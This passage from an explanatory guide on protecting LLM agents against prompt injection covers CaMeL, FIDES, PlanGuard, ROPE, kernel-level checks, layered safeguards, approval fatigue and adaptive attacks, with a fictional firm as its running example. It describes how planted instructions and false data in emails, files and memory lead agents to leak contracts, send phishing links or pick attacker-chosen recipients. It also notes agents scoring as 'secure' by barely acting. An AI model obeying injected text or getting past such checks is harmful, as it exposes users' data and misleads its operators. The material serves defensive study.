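The labels in this example follow only the data that goes into each value. But Tom's text also determined whether the program sent a reply at all. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks this influence too, so the reply would carry Tom's label, and the policy might require Priya to confirm every reply. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested planted false data as well as planted instructions on agents running GPT-5.2. The false-data attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with ordinary policies and never in strict mode. Every other defence in the test let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of them.

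CaMeL also does well against planted instructions that an attacker adapts to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrites injections based on whether earlier versions worked. PIGuard, one of the input filters, stopped every static attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in harmless tasks completed.

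How many tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on the set-up. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its completion rate on the AgentDojo benchmark as 67%. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released code on the same benchmark, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Documentation may account for some of the difference. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the output format. Adding the format takes a firm a modest amount of work, once for each set of tools.

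An agent can also get a perfect security score by doing hardly anything. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent had made at most two tool calls.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to them, but two attacks that tampered with what the screen displayed got past the added checks.

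### FIDES and the flow of information

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique that security researchers developed long before language models. Microsoft's FIDES applies it to an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data two labels, one for who could have written it and one for who may read it. When the agent combines *x* and *y*, the labels combine too:

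writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Priya and Tom may read an email, and Priya and the accounts department may read a contract, then only Priya may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the summary.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows an action with consequences only if trusted data alone led to it. The second, a confidentiality policy, allows information to be sent only to people listed as its permitted readers. The confidentiality policy limits what a successful injection can leak, but would not prevent the injection by itself.

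In a simple agent, one email from an outsider would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text under a name, as the dual LLM does, but only when the text would make the conversation less trusted. The planner still receives any trusted fields directly.

Sometimes the planner needs information from an email to choose the next step. FIDES can send a question about the email to an isolated reader and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, whereas 200 characters drawn from a set of 64 can carry 1,200 bits. A firm could therefore allow a yes or no from an outsider's email to influence a consequential action, but refuse free text.

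In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES let through no real injections when its policies were switched on. But Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Priya's firm won't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to mark more of them as untrusted, and its agent would complete fewer tasks. Even with fewer fields marked, the FIDES agent completed an average of 50% of harmless tasks across the four simulated workplaces, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. A simple agent under the same kind of policies completed 42%, so hiding the text recovered some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model that used the hidden values better, the lead over the simple agent grew to 16 points.

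FIDES tracks the data that the agent passes on, but it doesn't track what someone could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because a stricter rule would forbid almost any outgoing action after the agent had read something confidential.

### Comparing actions with the request

A firm can keep its existing agent and compare each tool call with what the user asked for. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, do this with a separate planner that receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes down the calls it expects. When the real agent makes a call, the software handles it in one of three ways:

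- If the call matches an expected one exactly, it goes ahead.
- If the tool isn't on the list, the software blocks the call.
- If the tool is right but the details differ, a language model decides whether the difference is innocent.

On the 1,054 cases of the InjecAgent benchmark, PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero and wrongly blocked 1.49% of harmless cases. When it used exact matching alone, without the language model, it wrongly blocked 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other.

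The 72.8% overstates the normal risk, because Gong and Deng told the test agent to obey any command it found in a tool's results, so that the model's own caution wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. The zero may overstate how well the defence works. The attacks were static, and InjecAgent has 62 attacker tools but only 17 user tools, so no user task needed at least 45 of the attacker tools. A list of expected tools is very good at stopping attacks that rely on unneeded tools.

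Priya's assistant would rely more on the language model. A plan based only on her request can't name Tom as the person who will ask, so the reply to him could never match it exactly. The judge would decide, based partly on the agent's own reasoning, which an injected email may already have influenced.

Two similar systems adjust their restrictions during the task. Progent writes rules about which tools the agent may use and updates them as results arrive. DRIFT predicts a sequence of steps and has a language model judge any departure from it.

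### Checking where each value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent free to choose its own steps and checks only the sensitive details of its actions, such as the recipient of a payment. A detail is acceptable if its exact value appears in a source the user authorised. The source can be the user's own request, an authenticated sender the user named, or a protected record such as the user's past orders.

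A language model reads the request and selects a rule for each sensitive detail before the agent reads any outside text. Ordinary code then checks each detail against its rule. If Priya asks the assistant to answer Tom, the code accepts his verified address but rejects one that appears only in a stranger's email, however the email presents it. Ma and colleagues prove that rewording untrusted text can't change the decision on a given value, provided the platform accurately records where each value came from and the firm has listed every sensitive detail.

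With ROPE, attacks on four models succeeded between 0.2% and 0.3% of the time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. The agents kept up to 84% of the task completion they had without a defence. Adaptive attacks made almost no difference. The same attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT on one model from 7.1% to 28.5%, probably because DRIFT's judge reads text that the attacker can rewrite.

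ROPE's definition of a trusted source is looser than the firm's. If Priya tells the assistant to do what Tom's email asks, everything in that email counts as trusted under ROPE, including any address, because she named the sender. To enforce its rule that outsiders' text never chooses a recipient, the firm would need a stricter setting for recipients.

### Enforcement in the operating system

All these designs check tool calls, so they can miss what a program does after an approved call starts it. Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A check in the kernel therefore applies to every program the agent starts on that machine, directly or indirectly.

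*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which compares these operations with the user's request. Argus stops only the offending process and sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can try another way to finish the task. An administrator can attach Argus to an existing agent without changing the agent's code.

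In tests with real command-line tools and four leading models, Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks (range 61.1% to 100%) and kept at least 96.8% of the agents' usefulness. About a quarter of attacks got through, partly because at this level a reply to Tom looks much like a reply to a stranger. Both are connections to the same mail server.

A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses, is a blunter alternative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

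### Tasks that depend on what a document says

The designs that fix a plan early do badly when the right next step is in a document. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. About 20 depend on data under Costa and colleagues' broader definition. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require a change of plan, and each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in first. The table shows results from both benchmarks, using static attacks.

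| Design | Benchmark and model | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | The same, with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo | 0.8% | 64% | 64% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 1.7% | 7% | 53% |
| Tool Filter | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 4.2% | 8% | 53% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 0.8% | 30% | 53% |
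| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 37% | 47% |

CaMeL's completion rate was zero with all four models in the main comparison. A program written from the request alone can't include a step that the planner learns about later. AgentSys lost no performance on AgentDojo, but that benchmark has few tasks of this difficult kind. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old models, and a current planner would probably handle the hidden values and formats better, but it still couldn't plan a step that depends on an email it isn't allowed to read.

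Vague requests are also riskier. Ma and colleagues' *AutoDojo* study sorted requests by how much they left for outside text to decide. Static attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let a document determine the action, and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more precise kinds of request. "Tell Tom the date of the site visit" is therefore safer than "deal with whatever's in my inbox", and it gives every design in this section more information for deciding what the agent may do.

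Some tasks cannot be automated safely. In one of ROPE's tests, a user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE refused. A forged number would have had the same origin as the real one, so checking the origin could not have distinguished them.

### Harm within the permitted actions

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their two benchmarks. In 23 cases, the agent made no harmful tool call, but its answer recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen. In the remaining seven, the request let untrusted text alone determine a sensitive value.

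Priya faces the same risks. In the CaMeL trace, the fifth email could still distort its own summary, and a false date in the project plan would reach Tom with correct labels. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer, so the firm still needs its output checks. CaMeL also trusts the user's prompt, which could include text Priya pasted from a website.

The guarantees also depend on the policies being right. If the firm marks a shared mailbox as a trusted source, CaMeL will let strangers choose recipients. Willison quotes the CaMeL researchers' warning that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date, and says that even he struggles with such rules after two decades in application security.

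Having a model select the rules doesn't remove the problem. ROPE used Claude Opus 4.8 to select rules for each request, and Opus loosened two default settings across 60 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and attack success rose to 5.8%. When the software ignored every loosening, no attacks succeeded, but agents that used cheaper models to select the rules completed only 15% to 18% of harmless tasks, about half the rate with Opus.

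*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied how well ordinary users can block actions that go beyond an agent's instructions. Among the first 94 participants, policies they wrote beforehand blocked 25 percentage points fewer of these actions than asking them about each action did.

### Human approval

When a policy blocks a call, CaMeL can prompt Priya for approval, and Meta's Rule of Two also relies on a person as a fallback. This works only if the person reads the request. In the study of user-written policies, people who had to approve actions one by one allowed 40% of the excessive actions they were asked about (96 of 238).

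Repetition seems to make this worse. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company's experiment with planted dangerous commands is stronger evidence, because people caught only 13.6% of them. According to Hyrax, a software blog, people blocked about 17% of those commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

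Some users stop reading altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

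Asking users for approval less often should help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual approval prompts. Many of those rejections must be about quality, not safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Tallam and Miller recommend letting read-only actions through after a basic check, asking for a light confirmation of changes within the user's own files, and keeping the strictest approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the firm.

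What the approval question tells the user also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the question should say whether the user can undo the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Its proposed approval screen links a new request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. If the assistant had searched for contracts and then drafted an email to a stranger, a box reading "Send this email?" would leave Priya to work out the connection. The origin labels already contain the information she needs, so the box could show that the attachment is a contract from the shared files and that the address came from an email by someone she has never written to.

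## Make all the checks apply one policy

An approval box can show where an attachment and an address came from only if earlier checks recorded their sources and the application passed those records on. Priya's firm may now have a mail filter, file permissions, an answer scanner and a monitor for tool calls, perhaps from four suppliers. Natanzi and Tang observe that such defences rarely work well together. Each may work well alone and still fail when an attack first influences retrieval, then a summary and finally a tool call.

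### One policy for every stage

The firm should keep its five rules in one file that every check reads. The file also has to define the terms in those rules, such as who counts as an outsider, and set the threshold for each filter. If the firm decides that Tom is an outsider despite his guest account, someone changes one entry, and mail and file sharing both treat him as an outsider. The file should also contain the exact question given to any model that acts as a judge, because the wording strongly affects the model's verdicts.

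Each version of the file needs a number, and a request should normally finish under the version it started with. Otherwise the retrieval check might treat Tom as a colleague, and the mail check might treat him as an outsider a minute later. Withdrawing a permission is an exception and should take effect at once.

*Ghost in the Context* (2026) proposes attaching a manifest to each request that lists the policies in force and a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the policy. A monitor then compares each proposed action with the stored policy, not with the model's account of it. A sentence in a shared document may look like company policy, but it has no authority because it didn't come from the policy file.

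Where a rule is precise enough, ordinary code should apply it. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into microsecond checks on tool calls. For comparison, having a language model read the whole conversation before every call that changes something added 74% to the running time in simulated airline customer service.

Some designs have a model write extra rules for each task. *Trident* (2026) gives that model only the user's request, the root policy and the tool definitions. It withholds the planner's proposals because an attacker's text may already have influenced them. A monitor that isn't a language model then checks every model output in the system.

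### The same text, with its labels

The application should clean each text once and give the same result to the filter and the model. Cleaning would convert both versions of "Café" to one and reduce a formatted email to the plain text the model will read. The software can confirm the match by comparing hashes of the text the filter checked and the text about to enter the prompt. A separate check on the original can report what the cleaning removed, such as words hidden from Priya's screen. Natanzi and Tang recommend cleaning and isolating tool results in the same way as web pages.

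Labels have to stay attached to every copy of a text, including copies in the index and in memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes agents whose software inserts stored memories into the system prompt at the start of each session. Text that first arrived in an email then bypasses defences built for tool results, and the model gives it the same high trust as the operator's instructions. If the label is kept, the policy can treat Tom's sentence the same way in the inbox, the index and the memory. Text without a label should get the lowest level of trust.

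### A check on each side of every call

The application should check any new text before it enters the prompt for a model call, then check what the model wrote. It should also check the request and result of each tool call. Priya's request involved three model calls and three tool calls, so there were twelve points to check, though one program can cover several of them.

Common toolkits don't cover all of these points automatically. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guardrails run only on the tools that a developer attached them to. If the firm split its assistant into a planner and a mail reader, the mail reader could process a stranger's email with no input or output guardrail.

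A check meant to stop an email must also finish before the software sends it. By default, OpenAI's toolkit starts input guardrails alongside the model and tool calls, so a tool may already have acted when a guardrail detects a problem.

An answer on the Microsoft Q&A forum discusses a custom filter that worked when a developer tested the model directly but not when an agent called the same model. This is weak evidence about the product, but it suggests a useful test in which the firm sends the same known text through every route and compares the verdicts.

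### When a check fails or times out

A check can also fail to run. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library then continues as though the check had found nothing, so a developer who misspells the name of the model behind a guardrail could run an application with no working guardrail and see no error. A strict mode raises an error instead.

Stopping everything when a check fails to finish is safer, but it means abandoning some of Priya's tasks. For example, if each of twelve checks fails to finish once in a thousand times, independently of the others, about 1.2% of her requests (1 − 0.999¹²) will have at least one failed check. The policy should therefore specify a response to each check's failure that protects her without always abandoning the task.

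| Check that fails | What the application does |
|---|---|
| Injection filter on an email | Lists the sender and marks the email as unchecked, but keeps its text from the model |
| File permissions | Returns no passages |
| Check on an answer | Holds the answer and tries once more |
| Check on an outgoing email | Saves the email as a draft |
| Log | Allows reading but not sending |

The policy also has to specify what happens when checks give different results. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor in which any layer can block a tool call, even if the others would allow it.

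A "review" verdict also needs a rule, because it is useful only if somebody reviews the case. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a judge that returned "review" for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those verdicts counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, so a firm with nobody to review cases should plan on 9.8%.

### One log for each request

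Every check should write to one log under the same request number. If the filter missed the attack and the model obeyed it, the main entries for the fifth email might look like this:

| Stage | What the log records | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Priya's request; policy version 12 | Allow |
| Tool result | Fifth email; outsider's text; filter score 0.41, threshold 0.5 | Allow as data only |
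| Retrieval | A contract; Priya may open it | Allow |
| Action | Email with the contract attached; address taken from the fifth email; model version | Refuse under rules 1 and 2 |
| Output | Summary with a notice about the blocked email | Show |

If the firm kept separate logs, it would have an email that passed its filter, an ordinary file search and an unexplained refusal. By reading the entries together, it can trace the refusal to the email and use that email as an example of what its filter misses. *Ghost in the Context* recommends recording separately whether the model proposed an action, whether the monitor blocked it and whether it took place. Otherwise, a count of blocked actions would hide how often the model itself went wrong.

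Natanzi and Tang would also log document identifiers, detector scores, human approvals and the model version. The version matters because a service may not supply the model requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but the service supplied Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, only a field recorded with each call revealed the substitution. A firm that logged only the model it requested could mistakenly blame its policy for a change in behaviour caused by a different model.

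Each log entry can include a hash of the one before it, so that altering or deleting an entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. If the log copies Priya's mail, it can leak that mail too. It should hold identifiers and hashes instead of full text where possible, and the firm should limit who can read the log and how long it is kept.

### What several checks miss together

Defence in depth means using several protections so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that stacking safeguards can dramatically reduce the chance of failure. The size of the reduction depends on whether the safeguards fail together.

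The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the firm has three checks that each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks get past all three for a shared reason, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the checks handles well. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. Together the checks miss

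0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

That is fifty times as many, although each check would get exactly the same score as before in a test of its own.

Adding checks can also increase false alarms. If any check can block a text and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, three independent checks block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of harmless texts. If all three flag the same harmless texts, they block only 1%. Three very similar checks cause fewer false alarms than three different ones, but they add little protection beyond what one provides.

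Yang measured the overlap on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. In the table, a request for review counts as a catch.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
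| Rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share missed by both is

p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checks miss exactly the same cases. For the two judges φ is about 0.43, which adds roughly four percentage points to the 1.1%.

Yang expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent layers, which is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the miss rates. The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105), and the rules with a judge to about 2.1. Using judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

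A check's own score is also a poor guide to what it adds to the other checks. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate by 20%, but the sets of three judges already stopped every attack the rules newly caught.

The rules' developers had tuned them on some of the test cases, and the rules missed 52.9% in an area they didn't cover. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt, and such an attacker could write an action that matches none of the rules. Yang found no sign of a link between the rules' failures and the judges' failures, but that doesn't establish that they fail independently.

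Even measurements of overlap may not predict how an assembled system behaves. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked an old open model, Vicuna-7B, behind up to seven defences against jailbreaks. They tested six of the defences separately and predicted that the six together would let through 47% of harmful requests, but the combination let through 57%. All seven together refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. When each defence ran alone, at least one of the seven refused only 60% of those requests. Two of the defences change what the model reads, so combining them caused refusals that neither caused alone.

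The seventh defence, a guard model, cut attack success from 74% to 3% by itself, and all seven together cut it to 2%. Five of the other six had no clear effect on their own. A firm that counted layers would have overestimated its protection, so its checks should use different inputs and different methods. Priya's assistant would be better protected by a model that judges an email's wording and code that compares the recipient with the origin labels than by two models reading the same email.

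### What each layer added in a test with repeated attacks

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a combination of this kind in November. The input layer marks the user's message as data, as in spotlighting, and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. In the output layer, the same model rereads its answer in a fresh context, without the attacker's message, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it looks harmful. The attacks were jailbreaks typed by the user, so the paper's percentages don't apply to injected emails.

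Bayoumi and colleagues tested two small open models with 300 harmful requests. In the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten attempts at each request and could revise its wording after every failure. The table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, static | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
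| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, with the output check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

In the static test on Qwen, spotlighting alone allowed 20.3% of attacks. Adding the reminder, which completes the input layer, lowered this to 18.3%, and adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. On Llama, the output check improved the result by only two points, and the whole system's lead over the reminder under adaptive attack could be due to chance. The check depends on how well the model recognises harm in its own answers, which varies by model.

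Bayoumi and colleagues say a second input defence adds little because both defences depend on the model obeying an added instruction. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that succeeded against spotlighting in the adaptive test also succeeded against the reminder. If the two defences had failed independently, the figure would have been about 60%, the overall success rate of attacks against the reminder. The overlap is therefore only about 13 percentage points higher than chance would produce.

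An earlier version of the system had a shared failure built into its design. To spare harmless requests, Bayoumi and colleagues used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. It judged 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, so these received no defence. They accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, and the researchers removed the classifier. Putting a cheap filter in front of expensive ones saves money but carries the same risk, because the expensive filters never check what it misses.

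The final system wrongly refused 19.6% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests on Qwen, up from 9.6%, and 25.6% on Llama, up from 8.0%. The input layer caused most of these refusals. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that a lighter combination of checks may be possible, though they didn't test the output check alone.

An output check can be stronger when code rather than the model makes the decision. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code let none of the test's secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Like the scanner for private data, such a filter works only for secrets the firm can specify exactly.

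### The same defences in different settings

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested injections that reach an agent by several routes. The agents worked at a command line on 40 tasks, such as fixing software. The researchers planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and program output. Without defences, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs across 19 models.

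They compared defences on a harder set of 20 attacks, using the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable and five of the models.

| Defence | Average attack success | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | |
| Instruction to follow only the user's task, repeated after every result | 14.3% | Down to 1.4% for Qwen3-4B |
| Markers that name the source of each text | 25.7% | Lower for all five models |
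| Rewriting text in neutral language | 41.9% | Higher than with no defence for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% | |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% | |

Nguyen and colleagues report these results by model, not by route, so the averages don't show whether, for example, markers protect file contents better than program output. INFUSE records each text's route, so a firm could use it to make that comparison. The attacks were fixed, and some defences ran on fewer tasks than others, so small differences between rows mean little.

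The repeated instruction did best, but its side effect on task completion varied by model. The completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. One policy can therefore need different settings for different models.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own test agent and repeated them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original agent, but the drop is large enough that results from one application are a poor guide to results in another.

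Limits on actions did well in other tests but made no clear improvement here. The researchers adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to an agent whose only tool is the command line. With Progent, attack success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. The results were probably weak because a command is free text, which a program has to interpret before it can apply a rule. Priya's mail tool has a separate field for the recipient, so code can check the address directly. SecAlign's training did cut attack success on two Llama models, from 25.8% to 11.5% and from 29.6% to 7.8%.

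### A central gateway or checks in each application

The firm can put its checks in a central gateway that every application uses to reach models and tools, or build them into each application. The table compares the two options.

| | Central gateway | Checks in each application |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | Calls and results from every application that uses it | The user's request, the conversation and what the screen will display |
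| Changing the policy | One change covers every application | Every application has to load the new version |
| What it leaves uncovered | Actions that bypass it, and whatever happens on the user's screen | Applications, agents or tools to which nobody added the check |
| Effect of a breakdown | Every application may lose its tools | Usually only one application is affected |

The monitor in *Causality Laundering* is a gateway that every tool call passes through. It runs as a separate process, so the agent can't alter its rules. The firm can close off any other path to the tools by giving only the gateway the passwords for its mail and file systems. Applications then couldn't send mail directly.

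A gateway still relies on the application for origin labels, and it doesn't cover images that Priya's browser loads directly. The firm therefore needs the gateway to handle tool calls and the shared log, and the application to handle labels and display. Both must read the same policy file.

*Agenra* (2026), which uses mathematical proofs to verify the core of such a monitor, lists problems that even a correct monitor doesn't prevent. The monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. A trusted search tool may return text that an attacker wrote. If an attacker has altered the staff directory, the monitor can follow its rules exactly and still approve an email to the wrong address, because the false entry would carry a trusted label. The firm therefore has to protect the directory itself.

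## Test the whole pipeline and decide whether to run it

Testing the monitor alone would not reveal a false entry in the staff directory, so Priya's firm has to attack the finished assistant, with the model, filters, index and mail code connected as they will be in daily use. It should use a copy with fake mailboxes and files so that a successful attack does no harm.

### Decide in advance what counts as a failure

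The firm's five rules describe what must never happen, so to test them it needs code that can check afterwards whether the assistant broke one. For the rule about recipients, the code can compare the recipients of every message that reached the test mail server with the addresses that Priya and the verified sender records supplied. For the rule about misleading summaries, a person needs to read at least a sample of the results. Grading can also go wrong. Anthropic and Gray Swan had to correct grading errors in one of their benchmarks, and Anthropic warned that the new figures might not match those in its earlier system cards.

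The definition of a successful attack should be broad. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) counts any unauthorised side effect. If a stranger's test email demands contracts and the assistant sends them a site drawing instead, a grader that checks only for contracts would wrongly record a successful defence.

The firm should also set its limits before it has any results, while nobody is yet impatient to launch. They might look like this:

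| What the firm measures | Limit for release |
|---|---|
| Messages to an address that an outsider chose, forbidden files retrieved, outside content loaded (rules 1, 3 and 4) | None in any test, because code enforces these rules and one failure means the code is faulty |
| Files attached to outside mail without Priya's request (rule 2) | None in any test |
| Replies whose wording reveals something from a file (rule 2) | Under 1% of attack scenarios |
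| Summaries that vouch for a false message (rule 5) | Under 5% of attack scenarios |
| Ordinary tasks completed | At least 95% of the number completed with the checks off |
| Harmless emails flagged | Under 0.05% |

Showing that the failure rate is below a low limit takes many tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To claim a rate under 1%, the firm would need about 300 different scenarios without a failure. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports a range for each of its results. Where an attack never succeeded in 144 cases, the upper end of the range is 2.6%, calculated with a slightly more cautious method.

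### Test each stage, then everything together

Testing each stage alone is quick and shows where a fault is. The firm can give the mail filter a fixed set of emails, search for a file from an account that can't open it, and ask the mail tool to write to an unapproved address. It should then plant attacks in every route to the model, including the inbox, shared files, calendar and memory, and record which route each attack took, as INFUSE did for command-line agents.

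Each defence needs a comparison with the same system without it. Anthropic did this for its Chrome extension by running the same automated attacker against three configurations. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attempts succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% against the model with its old safeguards and 1.4% against the model with improved ones. The old safeguards had hardly changed the rate, which Anthropic could not have seen without testing the model alone.

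*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for a program that allows or refuses tool calls. It tests an undefended agent against a standard attack, then a defended agent against a standard attack and an adaptive one. The tasks stay the same, and three runs of each condition show how much the results vary by chance. Priya's firm should also test the undefended agent against an adaptive attack. If that attack fails too, the attacker was too weak for the test to prove much about the defence.

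Tests should record the attack success rate and also how often the agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) does. If Priya's assistant stopped work whenever an email looked odd, anyone who knew her address could stop it by sending an odd email.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

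Adaptive testing is the most laborious part of the procedure, and a firm may be tempted to skip it. The best argument for doing it is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated method, each of which proposed an attack, observed the result and tried to improve the attack. For each defence, they chose the kind that seemed most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table shows the automated results.

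| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt to separate instructions from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds a specially optimised passage to the prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate instructions and data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model in the same way as SecAlign, its predecessor | 96% |
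| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model against harmful answers | 100% |
| Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |

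Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A firm choosing a defence based on those figures would have thought all three were nearly unbreakable.

PIGuard performed best among the filters, though 71% is still a poor result. Its lead may come partly from flagging text too readily, as it did with harmless tool outputs in Liu's tests.

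The human participants succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on a selected subset, where people collectively succeeded in 100% of cases and the search in 69%. The firm therefore shouldn't rely on automated search alone. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time trying to break their own defence and to give outside testers full details of how it works.

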